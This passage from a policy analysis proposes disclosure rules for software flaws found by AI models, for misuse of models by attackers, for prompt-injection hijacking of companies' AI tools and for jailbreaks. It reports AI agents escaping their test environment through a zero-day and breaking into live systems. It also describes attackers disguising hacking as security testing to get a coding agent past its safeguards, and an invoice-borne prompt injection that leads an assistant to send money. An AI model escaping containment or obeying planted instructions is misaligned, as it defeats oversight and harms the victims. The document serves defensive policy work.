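None of these bills appears to have reached a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* shows that Moran's bill gained two Democratic cosponsors in August but records no votes. Lieu told CNBC that month that the Kill Switch Act needed to pass in 2026 because AI agents were already hacking other companies (*AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

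All of these bills will soon expire unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that expire. Democrats, who won both houses in the November 2026 elections, will decide which bills get a hearing in the new Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a veto override to become law.

The change could help Lieu's approach more than Obernolte's. Lieu is one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI, which opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But Trahan and other Democrats support the FRONTIER Act, so that bill could also return.

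Much of the disagreement has been about state law. The June draft would have blocked states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the Act targets.

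Replacing those laws would improve reporting in some ways, since the federal trigger is wider and one report could serve the whole country. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and help enforce the federal law. But no state could try a stronger rule if the federal one proved too weak. A state law requiring AI developers to report software flaws might survive, because a flaw that nobody has exploited is not obviously an incident. A developer could still argue that such a law amounted to incident reporting, and the courts would have to decide.

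### Do any of these texts cover software flaws?

None of these laws or bills requires a developer to tell a maintainer about a flaw its model has found. Finding the image flaw would not be a critical safety incident under the state laws, because no model has deceived its developer and nobody has been harmed. It would not qualify under the FRONTIER Act's wider definition either. The EU AI Act also requires reports only when there is an incident, and the Kill Switch Act's reports cover dangerous events involving a company's own models.

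The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest. It would require a report when a model has capabilities that could materially help attackers, including by discovering vulnerabilities at a scale or speed that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. A developer in Anthropic's position would have to tell the Commerce Department that its model can find thousands of serious flaws, but one report about that ability could satisfy the duty without listing any of the flaws.

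Regulators might be able to extend two of these texts without a new law. Moran's bill would allow the Commerce Department to add other capabilities, incidents or circumstances related to serious harm to national security or public safety. A rule covering critical flaws in widely used software could plausibly meet that test, but one covering every minor bug could not. New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, but a developer would have good grounds to challenge a rule on ordinary software flaws because the RAISE Act is about catastrophic risk. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The state's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not what counts as an incident.

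Moran's bill would also cover some flaws through incident reports, which must include any "system vulnerability" known to the developer that helped cause the incident. After the July breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department what it knew about the zero-day that its agents used to escape. The department could probably have warned the software's maintainer, because the bill lets agencies use a report to prevent a risk. But the bill would not have required the department or OpenAI to warn the maintainer.

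## What could be required for flaws that models find?

A legislature that wanted the volunteers behind the image library to get a warning would have to decide which flaws a company must report, how soon, and what it must send. The first decision matters most because it can change the number of reports from a handful to tens of thousands.

### Which finds should trigger a report?

The widest trigger would cover every candidate, meaning every suspected flaw that a model finds. Anthropic would have filed 37,966 reports in the year to 2 November 2026, or about 104 a day, based on its own figures. For comparison, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new CVE entries worldwide in 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. If each report took an hour to check, Anthropic's alone would keep thirteen people busy for eight hours a day, every day of the year. This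 trigger would, however, prevent companies from delaying reports by leaving findings unreviewed.

A duty that began at confirmation would have produced 6,009 reports, about 16 a day, which two people could check at the same speed. It would have covered up to 4,147 flaws that nobody had reported to maintainers after outside review, minus any duplicates and bugs nobody will fix. Anthropic may also have sent some of these flaws to maintainers directly. The number could fall to 922 if all 3,225 direct reports concerned flaws that the outside firms had also confirmed. That much overlap is unlikely because Anthropic describes the direct reports as lacking the firms' independent check.

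This trigger is weak because the company controls when it confirms a finding. Requiring companies to review every candidate within 90 days would force Anthropic to get through its 31,590 unreviewed candidates at about 350 a day, twenty times as fast as its outside firms worked that year. A narrower rule is more realistic. For example, the law could treat a finding as confirmed after 30 days if the model rated it critical and produced a test that reliably triggers the fault. The company would then have to review the finding or send it labeled as unreviewed.

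Limiting the duty to serious flaws would reduce the volume further, but someone has to decide what is serious. In the sample that Anthropic published in May, the model rated 1,752 candidates high or critical, and reviewers agreed with that rating for 1,094 of them. A trigger based on the model's rating would also have required reports on the other 658, of which 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but less serious. A trigger based on the reviewers' rating would avoid those reports, but it would give a company a reason to rate flaws low. Anthropic's dashboard shows separate ratings from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer. A law could use the higher of the firm's and the maintainer's ratings, so that the finder's own rating would not determine whether a report is required.

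The duty could also be limited to widely used software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies issue CVE identifiers for flaws they find, and aims to focus their research on products with "meaningful adoption, deployment, or ecosystem significance". That guidance is sensible for a pilot but too vague for a law with fines. A government could instead publish a list of covered software, which would be easy to check but would miss specialised programs. For example, Anthropic's dashboard includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries in many countries use to manage patient and public health data but which would rank low by downloads.

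The narrowest trigger for disclosure is active exploitation, which the EU uses for manufacturers. It would add little here, because a company that searches code seldom knows whether attackers are exploiting the flaws it finds.

| Trigger | Reports from Anthropic's year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 37,966 | Recipients have to sort out the false alarms |
| Every confirmed flaw | 6,009 | A company can delay by not confirming |
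| Confirmed and serious | Fewer than 6,009 | Disputes over ratings |
| Confirmed and in widely used software | Fewer than 6,009 | Specialised software loses protection |
| Actively exploited | Probably very few | The report arrives after attacks have begun |

Confirmation of a flaw is the best trigger for telling maintainers, who need to know about minor flaws too. Severity is more useful for setting the deadline. For instance, a company might have seven days from confirmation to report a high or critical flaw, and 30 days for any other.

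### Three designs

The simplest design requires the company to notify the maintainer by a deadline. If the deadline were seven days and an employee confirmed the image flaw on 1 March, the volunteers would have a report by 8 March. No government would hold the details, and the people who could fix the flaw would get them first.

The burden falls on maintainers. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, but they were not spread evenly. The dashboard lists at least a dozen public CVE records each for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. A strict deadline would force a company to send such a project everything at once, even if its maintainers had asked for a slower pace. The law could avoid this by accepting a short notice first. A company might tell a project that it has twelve confirmed flaws to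 report, three of them critical, and ask how quickly to send the other nine. It would still have to send the three critical reports within seven days.

Under the second design, the company sends a regulator only the number of flaws and their ages. A quarterly return might show 400 confirmed high-severity flaws that the company had not yet reported, 150 of them more than 90 days old. The regulator would learn that something was wrong without receiving details that could be used in an attack. The return should count flaws by age band, because an average age can hide a few very old ones.

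Anthropic already publishes most of these totals, but outsiders have to work out the ages themselves. VulnCheck examined the disclosure ledger and found 191 entries that Anthropic seemed not to have reported. The ledger then held only 2,736 of the company's 26,153 findings, so VulnCheck's count could not include confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet entered. A regulator could also require a count of those flaws.

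The return would have to count flaws rather than identifiers. A company should also be able to correct it without a penalty if it explains the change, since duplicates may be found later, as they were at Anthropic in November. But a return would not ensure that flaws get fixed, because a company could comply while reporting a growing backlog every quarter.

Under the third design, a regulator would receive the full details of every flaw. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities in general. Developers and others would send evidence, in mandatory or voluntary reports, to a central clearinghouse, which would pass the important cases to people who could defend against them. The US government has begun planning a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, a June 2026 executive order told several agencies to set one up to keep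 AI scanning efforts from conflicting, validate the flaws that AI finds and coordinate the distribution of patches.

A body that saw every company's findings could notice when three of them had found the same flaw and send the maintainer one report instead of three. It could also warn hospitals about a flaw before it was published. But it would need enough staff to read about 80 reports a day if five companies confirmed flaws at Anthropic's rate. Its records of unfixed flaws would also be a target for thieves and spies.

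The first two designs work well together, because the maintainer gets the information it needs to fix the flaw and the regulator can see whether companies are sending that information. Government should receive full details only when it can act on them, such as by protecting a power grid or managing a flaw that no single maintainer can fix.

### What should a report contain?

A report on the image flaw could fit on one page.

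| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and versions | Releases 3.0 to 3.4, and the exact revision of the code that the model examined |
| Fault | The library trusts the width stated in the file and writes past the end of its memory |
| Severity | High according to the company's reviewer, critical according to the model |
| Evidence | A small image that crashes the library, with steps to repeat the crash |
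| Conditions | The attacker must get someone to open the image, but needs no password |
| AI origin | A model found the flaw and a person confirmed it on 1 March |
| Suggested fix | Check the width before reserving memory. Nobody has tested this on older releases |
| Known attacks | None |

This would not be much extra work for a careful company. Anthropic already records most of these details in its ledger documents, and leaves a field empty when it doesn't know the answer. A law should allow empty fields too, or companies will miss deadlines while they look for minor details. The CVE Program asks for similar content in its pilot, including ranges of affected versions and, where feasible, a proposed fix, unless the maintainer has said they don't want one.

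Evidence protects maintainers from bad reports. The bulletin *Policy Pulse* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, accepted only one of five vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos had identified. It concludes that anyone receiving AI-assisted reports should insist on a patch or a test that reproduces the fault. Five reports are too few to establish an error rate, and the result is not comparable to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, because that figure includes real bugs that maintainers do not consider security problems. The field on conditions is needed because a crash proves that the bug exists, but the maintainer also needs to know whether an attacker could reach it in normal use.

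The AI-origin label shows maintainers how much checking has taken place and lets projects handle such reports separately. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also wants a standard machine-readable format and faster handling for findings with strong evidence (*Policy Pulse*). A common format would help software spot duplicates before a volunteer reads them.

The required report should not include a working exploit. If an image file crashes a phone app, for example, that file shows the maintainer where the fault is. The maintainer seldom needs an exploit that uses the crash to take control of the phone to write a fix, and anyone who broke into the maintainer's email could use the exploit immediately. Requiring one would also make companies build attacks they might otherwise never build.

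Proving a flaw is not always clearly separate from exploiting it. With the Ghost flaw, the request that proves the fault also reads the database. A finder can make the proof less dangerous by having it retrieve the database's version number instead of customers' records. A hash of the test file is enough for a regulator to check later what the company had. Anthropic's ledger documents already include a hash of the proof of concept instead of the file itself.

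### Finds made by accident, by customers or without permission

Companies sometimes find flaws while measuring something else. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days during an evaluation, *Policy Pulse* reported, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had used another to escape their test environment. A duty limited to deliberate searches for flaws would not cover any of the three, so it should apply to any confirmed flaw, whatever the company was trying to do.

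Confirmation is harder to define when a model finds the flaw, because it's possible that no one has read the record of the test. But an evaluation that automatically awards a point when the model breaks into a program has already checked that the attack works. The law could count that as confirmation if the target was a current version of real software. The company would first have to rule out flaws that the test's designers had planted or copied from old advisories, which would take some staff time. If an outside tester ran the evaluation, one report from either the tester or the company should be enough.

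When a customer uses a model to find a flaw, it makes more sense for the customer, rather than the developer, to report it. A bank that uses Claude to find flaws knows which ones it has confirmed. A law that made Anthropic report them would force Anthropic to inspect the bank's work, including a great deal of confidential material.

That would cover many more companies, including small ones with no security staff. A government could start with organisations that have special access to the most capable models. AI companies already vet these customers. OpenAI restricts its advanced hacking capabilities to participants in a programme called Daybreak Blue, and Google says it is working with more than 650 partners on its own defensive tools, according to *Policy Pulse*. A duty to report flaws could be a condition of access. Flaws in software that only the customer uses should be exempt, as there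 is no one else to warn.

A legal duty to report flaws could make finders who tested software without permission report their own offences, unless the duty is limited to authorised testing. Anyone can legally read most open-source code, but a closed-source product's terms may forbid reverse engineering, and attacking a live service can be a crime. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation.

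Existing protections are narrow. In June, *Policy Pulse* reported that a draft British defence for security researchers would cover about 300 of 69,600 professionals, and only for scanning. In the US, an exemption from copyright law allows good-faith security research, but supporters have to seek its renewal every three years.

Exempting unauthorised research from reporting would reward companies for not asking permission. A better rule would require the report but prevent the authorities or the software's maker from using it as evidence of the unauthorised testing. That protection should cover examining a copy of a program on one's own computer, but not breaking into a company's live systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

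### Flaws that no maintainer can fix

A duty to notify the maintainer does not work if the software no longer has one. AI companies are likely to find more flaws in such software because the CVE Program encourages them to test products from unresponsive suppliers. A law could require companies to go to a coordinator instead, as Anthropic's policy does, but CERT/CC, one such coordinator, can decline cases, so the government would have to fund one that must accept them. The coordinator could ask companies that still use the software to repair it together, or advise everyone to remove it. Publishing the details without such advice would mainly help attackers.

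Weaknesses in cryptography are harder still, because thousands of products may rely on the same mathematics. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting and digitally signing data. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on old 1,024-bit RSA keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes them in detail.

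In the first, AI agents forged a signature using as much computation as one processor core could do in 391 years. An earlier experiment by another group needed 1,380 years' worth. The agents finished in 3.2 days by using up to 300,000 cores at a time. The attack also requires about four billion requests to the device that signs documents, and the researchers simulated that device in software.

The second result is theoretical. An attacker who wants to break many keys could do some of the computation once, which would take about as much work as breaking one key, and then break each key with about a thirtieth of the usual work. Breaking 100 keys would take a little over four times as much work as breaking one, instead of 100 times as much. Nobody has yet implemented the method.

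There was no single maintainer to notify, and no patch could restore the old keys' strength. But publication did little damage. The US standards agency NIST already bars new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, although it lets people verify existing ones. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

A weakness in a new method can be easier to handle. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found one in HAWK, a proposed signature method that NIST was evaluating. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the attack cut the work of breaking the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. Anthropic noted that doubling the key size would have removed many of HAWK's advantages. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and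 withdrew the method. An ordinary duty to notify would have worked here, because the designers were easy to identify and could act before the public depended on their method.

The discoveries announced in December 2026 are a much harder case. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days before the companies' announcement, the White House cyber office (ONCD), NSA, and CISA had acknowledged the discoveries in a joint statement and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.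 The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Neither statement names the affected methods, an omission that Soghoian (2026) criticises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, leaving everyone else to rely on hints. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one elliptic curve, P-256, was broken. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed replacement that costs more and takes important systems offline.

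The government and the companies have a good reason to keep the attack itself secret, since replacing cryptography takes years. They have less reason to keep the name of the affected method secret for long, because an organisation with hundreds of systems needs the name to decide which to replace first. Naming the method would help a rival laboratory know where to look, but the rumours have already revealed some of that. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves argue that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which also weakens the case for withholding the name for long.

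For weaknesses like these, a disclosure minimum could require a report in two parts. The company would first send full details to the body responsible for the standard and to a small group of government and outside experts. This is the only kind of flaw for which sending full details to government is hard to avoid. The public would then learn which method was affected and what to use instead by a fixed date, perhaps 30 days later. The government could postpone that date if it gave the outside experts its reasons.

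### How would a floor differ from voluntary disclosure?

The table compares voluntary coordinated vulnerability disclosure with a floor that combines notice to maintainers and statistical returns to a regulator.

| Point | Voluntary practice | Possible floor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to report | The finder chooses | The finder must report once it has confirmed a flaw | Adds |
| First recipient | Usually the maintainer | The maintainer | Repeats |
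| Time to first report | Anthropic aims for "as soon as possible" | 7 or 30 days from confirmation, depending on severity | Adds |
| Pace | The finder agrees it with the project | Short notice first, then an agreed pace for less serious flaws | May conflict |
| Contents | Good reports include evidence and often a fix | Evidence is compulsory, a fix is optional | Mostly repeats |
| Silent maintainer | Anthropic goes to a coordinator after 15 days | The same, with a coordinator that must accept the case | Adds |
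| Publication | Each finder sets its own date | No change for ordinary flaws | Leaves alone |
| Backlog | Anthropic publishes totals by choice | A regulator receives totals and ages | Adds |
| Customers' finds | The customer chooses | Customers with special access must report | Adds |
| No single maker | Anthropic aims to notify affected parties | A split report to experts and the public | Adds, may conflict |

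A company that already follows a good policy would notice the change mainly in its backlog. It could no longer hold a confirmed flaw for months just because it lacked the staff to write a report. It would have to hire more people, confirm fewer flaws or ask more maintainers to accept brief reports.

Governments would do best not to set a publication date, at least at first. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have chosen very different dates, and there is little evidence yet about which works best when models find the flaws. A compulsory date would also expose users of volunteer projects to attack if the projects could not finish a fix in time. The exception for cryptography is justified because users have to replace the flawed method themselves and cannot plan that work without knowing which method it is.

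Confidentiality agreements are more likely to conflict with a disclosure minimum. A company that tests a client's systems may have promised to keep everything it finds secret, including flaws in products the client bought from others. The minimum would have to override such promises, but only enough to let the company warn the product's maintainer. The warning could leave out the client's name.

The CVE Program's pilot could also cause confusion. Where a software maker cannot issue CVE identifiers, the AI company may assign one and publish a record after 72 hours if nobody else has done so. That rule alone would allow a public record weeks before a fix. But companies in the pilot are also told to notify maintainers first and avoid exposing unfixed flaws, so the 72-hour rule presumably doesn't override an agreed period of secrecy. A law that referred to the pilot would need to make this explicit.

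In the EU, the disclosure minimum would partly duplicate a duty to report flaws in components, which begins in December 2027. One message to the maintainer should satisfy both rules, since a second would only give the maintainer more to read.

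## What could be required for misuse and broken safeguards?

A developer that catches an attacker using its model may know which company the attacker is targeting before that company does. The state laws on critical safety incidents would rarely require the developer to disclose this, because most misuse causes far less harm than is needed to trigger them. Whether the intended victim is warned is therefore mainly up to the developer.

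### What developers publish by choice

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on how criminals and governments misuse AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and who sometimes use several AI models in one operation. Tips between companies are therefore important. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later sent further information to other companies and the authorities.

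Some of these reports are detailed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. It also describes their requests for code to automate logins and includes an edited image that a likely fake account posted on X.

Google can also draw on break-in investigations by Mandiant, a business it owns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines these investigations with evidence from Google's Gemini models. Google has reported the first attacker it has seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, registered users can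 get the technical traces that Google collects.

In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026), Microsoft found that people still directed most attacks, using AI to do research, write convincing messages and malicious code, and sort stolen data.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known of these accounts is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

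The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and disguised the work as legitimate security testing. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But it also fabricated information, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

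Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more of the timeline in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after detection.

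Many security specialists were unhappy that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces defenders can search for in their own records, such as an internet address the attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant complaining that defenders had received none. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained nothing to act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and where the model failed.

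Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham said these partners included other frontier developers.

That answers part of the complaint, but a chemical manufacturer with no such agreement would have received nothing unless Anthropic contacted it as a target, and Anthropic has not said how many of the 30 targets it contacted. Anthropic also had fairly little reason to keep the attackers' addresses secret by November, because the group knew from the bans that it had been caught. Easterly also wanted the exact prompts, but Anthropic had better reason to withhold those, since other attackers could copy them.

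The press coverage shows why the basic facts need a standard form. CyberScoop began its article by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had counted 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. A form with separate boxes for targets and breaches would make that mistake less likely.

### Practice a year later

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives defenders much more usable information. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and for several cases it lists indicators such as internet addresses, domain names and the names of malicious apps. The deadline problem remains, since the public could have waited about nine months to read about an attack from December, though Anthropic may have told its partners much sooner.

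One case shows why such a wait matters. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. A file fingerprint might be useless within days against such a group. A description of the group's behaviour, such as its habit of registering its own devices on a victim's accounts, would stay useful to defenders for longer.

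In another case, Chinese-speaking operators misused Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic says it banned the accounts and added monitoring. It also says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners in each case where appropriate, but its account of this one does not mention telling the makers of the products.

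A misuse floor should explicitly cover cases where a developer's records show that an attacker has found a working exploit. The developer should then warn the product's maker within a day or so, without waiting to reproduce the flaw. The seven days suggested earlier for serious flaws would be too long, because the attacker already has the exploit.

### What should count as reportable misuse?

A real victim is the clearest trigger for disclosure. In the 2025 campaign, however, a law that applied only after a confirmed break-in would have covered just the handful of organisations the group got into. The other 25 or so also needed to know that a well-funded group had been looking for ways into their systems.

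The trigger for disclosure should include serious attempts at misuse. A law could define a serious attempt as using a model to try stolen passwords or an exploit against an identifiable system, apparently without permission. Directing an agent to log in to a hospital's system with a stolen password would meet that test, but only scanning the system or asking a chatbot how ransomware works would not.

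A developer cannot easily tell whether a user has permission to attack a system, because security firms run the same kinds of attacks on their own clients every day. Automated detection alone would produce many false accusations. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's million users are attackers, and that its detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 attackers and 9,990 innocent people, more than ten for every attacker it caught. A person should review the evidence before the developer reports anyone, and the law should limit how long that review can take, perhaps to three days for an attack that seems to be under way.

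A new capability can also deserve a report when there is no known victim. Examples include the exploit that Google discovered before the attacker could use it widely and the self-repairing malicious software. Only the authorities and other developers need these reports, which can describe what the model did without identifying any user. "New" is a vague standard, but the developer could compare the activity with what it and other developers have already published.

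The duty need not cover everything developers call misuse. Anthropic's September report also discusses influence operations, scams, weapons and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in one such campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic argues that the copied models lack its safeguards, so the public has some interest in knowing. But distillation mainly harms the developer, which already has a commercial reason to publicise it.

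### Warning victims and defenders

The table sets out one possible set of duties once a person at the developer has confirmed serious misuse.

| Who gets the information | Deadline | What they get | What the developer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended victim | 24 hours after the developer identifies it | Systems targeted, dates, what the attacker seems to have obtained, and which passwords to change | The attacker's full conversations with the model |
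| Other AI companies and security teams | 72 hours after confirmation | Indicators with their dates, and a description of the attacker's behaviour | Names of victims and account holders |
| The authority named in the law | 72 hours, then a full account within 30 days | Numbers of targets and breaches, what the model did, and how the developer responded | Conversations and identities, unless the authority has separate legal grounds to obtain them |

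If these rules had applied in 2025 and Anthropic had confirmed the espionage campaign on 16 September, it would have had to send the authority a short report by 19 September, about a week before the investigation ended, and a full one by 16 October. It would also have had to notify each target within a day of identifying it. None of this would have required Anthropic to publish anything before November.

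Warning a victim can be hard. A developer might see only an internet address, and a small company might mistake an unexpected message about hackers for a scam. The law could let the developer ask a national response team to deliver the warning, but the developer should remain responsible for checking that it arrived. Police may want a delay to watch the attackers. They should have to ask in writing and give an end date, because the victim is losing data in the meantime.

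One break-in can also have many victims. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The developer may not know who those customers are, but the provider can identify them, so the developer should warn the provider and tell it that customers' data is involved.

Developers also need to take care with indicators, because attackers often use other people's accounts. In the September report, a hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, so a developer that reported the account holder as the attacker would have accused a victim. The law should require developers to say how sure they are about who was using an account, and to correct any report that proves wrong.

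### What may a US provider hand over?

A federal duty to report misuse would have to fit with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what companies offering communication or data processing services to the public may reveal about their customers. The Act predates chatbots, so how far it covers conversations with them depends on how courts read its definitions, and a cautious developer will assume that it applies.

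The Act protects the contents of a communication more strictly than records about the customer, such as a name or an internet address. A company generally may not give contents to anyone without an exception, such as the user's consent or the need to protect the company's own rights or property. Another exception lets it give contents to the government in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company can share records more easily with another company, but it needs an exception or a legal demand to give them to the government. A developer can therefore send an attacker's internet address to a rival AI company more easily than to the police.

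The rules are especially unclear about whether a developer may warn the victim of an attack. Suppose an attacker types a hospital's stolen password into a prompt. The prompt is probably content, and the emergency exception covers only disclosure to government, not to the hospital. The developer could argue that its terms of service gave consent, or that it was protecting its own service from abuse, but its lawyers might prefer that it say nothing. A misuse floor should state plainly that a developer may tell victims what they need to protect themselves. It should not authorise sending whole conversations, which police can seek with a warrant.

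The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies share indicators of cyber threats despite other laws, protects them from lawsuits for doing so, and requires them to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. But sharing under the Act is optional, and the Act is temporary. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that it would expire the following month and called for a ten-year extension. A reporting duty should include its own legal protection, so that companies are still protected if Congress doesn't renew the Act.

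Federal law on child sexual abuse material offers a useful model. Under section 2258A of the criminal code, an online provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports. But the section does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material.

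That limit has a constitutional reason. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches because the law orders it to may count as the government's agent. A court could then throw out the evidence. A misuse floor could follow the same pattern by requiring developers to report what they actually know, with an exception to the privacy rules and no duty to read everyone's conversations.

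Reports of cyber misuse will need more human judgement than reports of abuse images. Software can recognise copies of known abuse images, and possessing them is illegal in almost any context, whereas a network scan may be a crime or a service that the network's owner has paid for. The reporting model also leaves a developer free to look less carefully and therefore know less.

### When a company's own AI tool is hijacked

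Operators need separate rules because an attacker may take over an AI tool that a company runs for its own staff or customers. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice sent to a payments company. The AI assistant that reads the company's invoices could then follow the instruction and send the attacker money. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the assistant fails to distinguish the document from its owner's instructions.

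The company might already have to report the theft under existing laws, so a special report would be useful mainly for explaining what happened to the tool. Laws such as NIS2 require information about an incident's severity and cause, but they don't specifically require information about AI. Other companies with similar tools would want to know how the attackers gained control, what the tool had permission to do, and whether a person had to approve its actions.

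A useful report would name the model and the assistant software, describe the kind of document that carried the instruction, and list the assistant's permissions and actions. It would also specify whether the weakness was in the company's own settings or in a product that others use. The invoice itself should go only to the people who have to repair the product.

The operator should tell the developer of the model and the maker of the assistant first, because they can warn other customers. Anthropic's September report shows how little time there may be. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then handed over the API keys it held. The criminal went on to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a 72-hour deadline would have expired after about 22 of them, and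 a 24-hour deadline after seven or eight.

An operator's duty to report could begin when a hijacked tool reveals secret information, moves money, changes a system or gives someone unauthorized access. Operators should not have to report every attempted hijacking, since anyone can put a malicious instruction on a web page and many tools will ignore it. A small company could meet this duty with a short message to its supplier, who would then handle any wider warning. For a stolen API key, the message might need to contain only the key's identifier and when the company thinks it lost control of the key.

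### Reporting ways past a model's safeguards

Attackers also depend on jailbreaks, which outsiders often have no way to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting any security flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them as eligible vulnerabilities.

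The 36% figure probably makes the largest developers look worse than they are. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science platforms. But a channel helps little if it excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. The first reason makes sense when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but it is unconvincing when the user wants help attacking a hospital, because that harm happens outside the session.

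The study covers policies up to August 2025, and some progress has been made since. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is still closed, and participants need express consent to disclose even problems that Anthropic has resolved.

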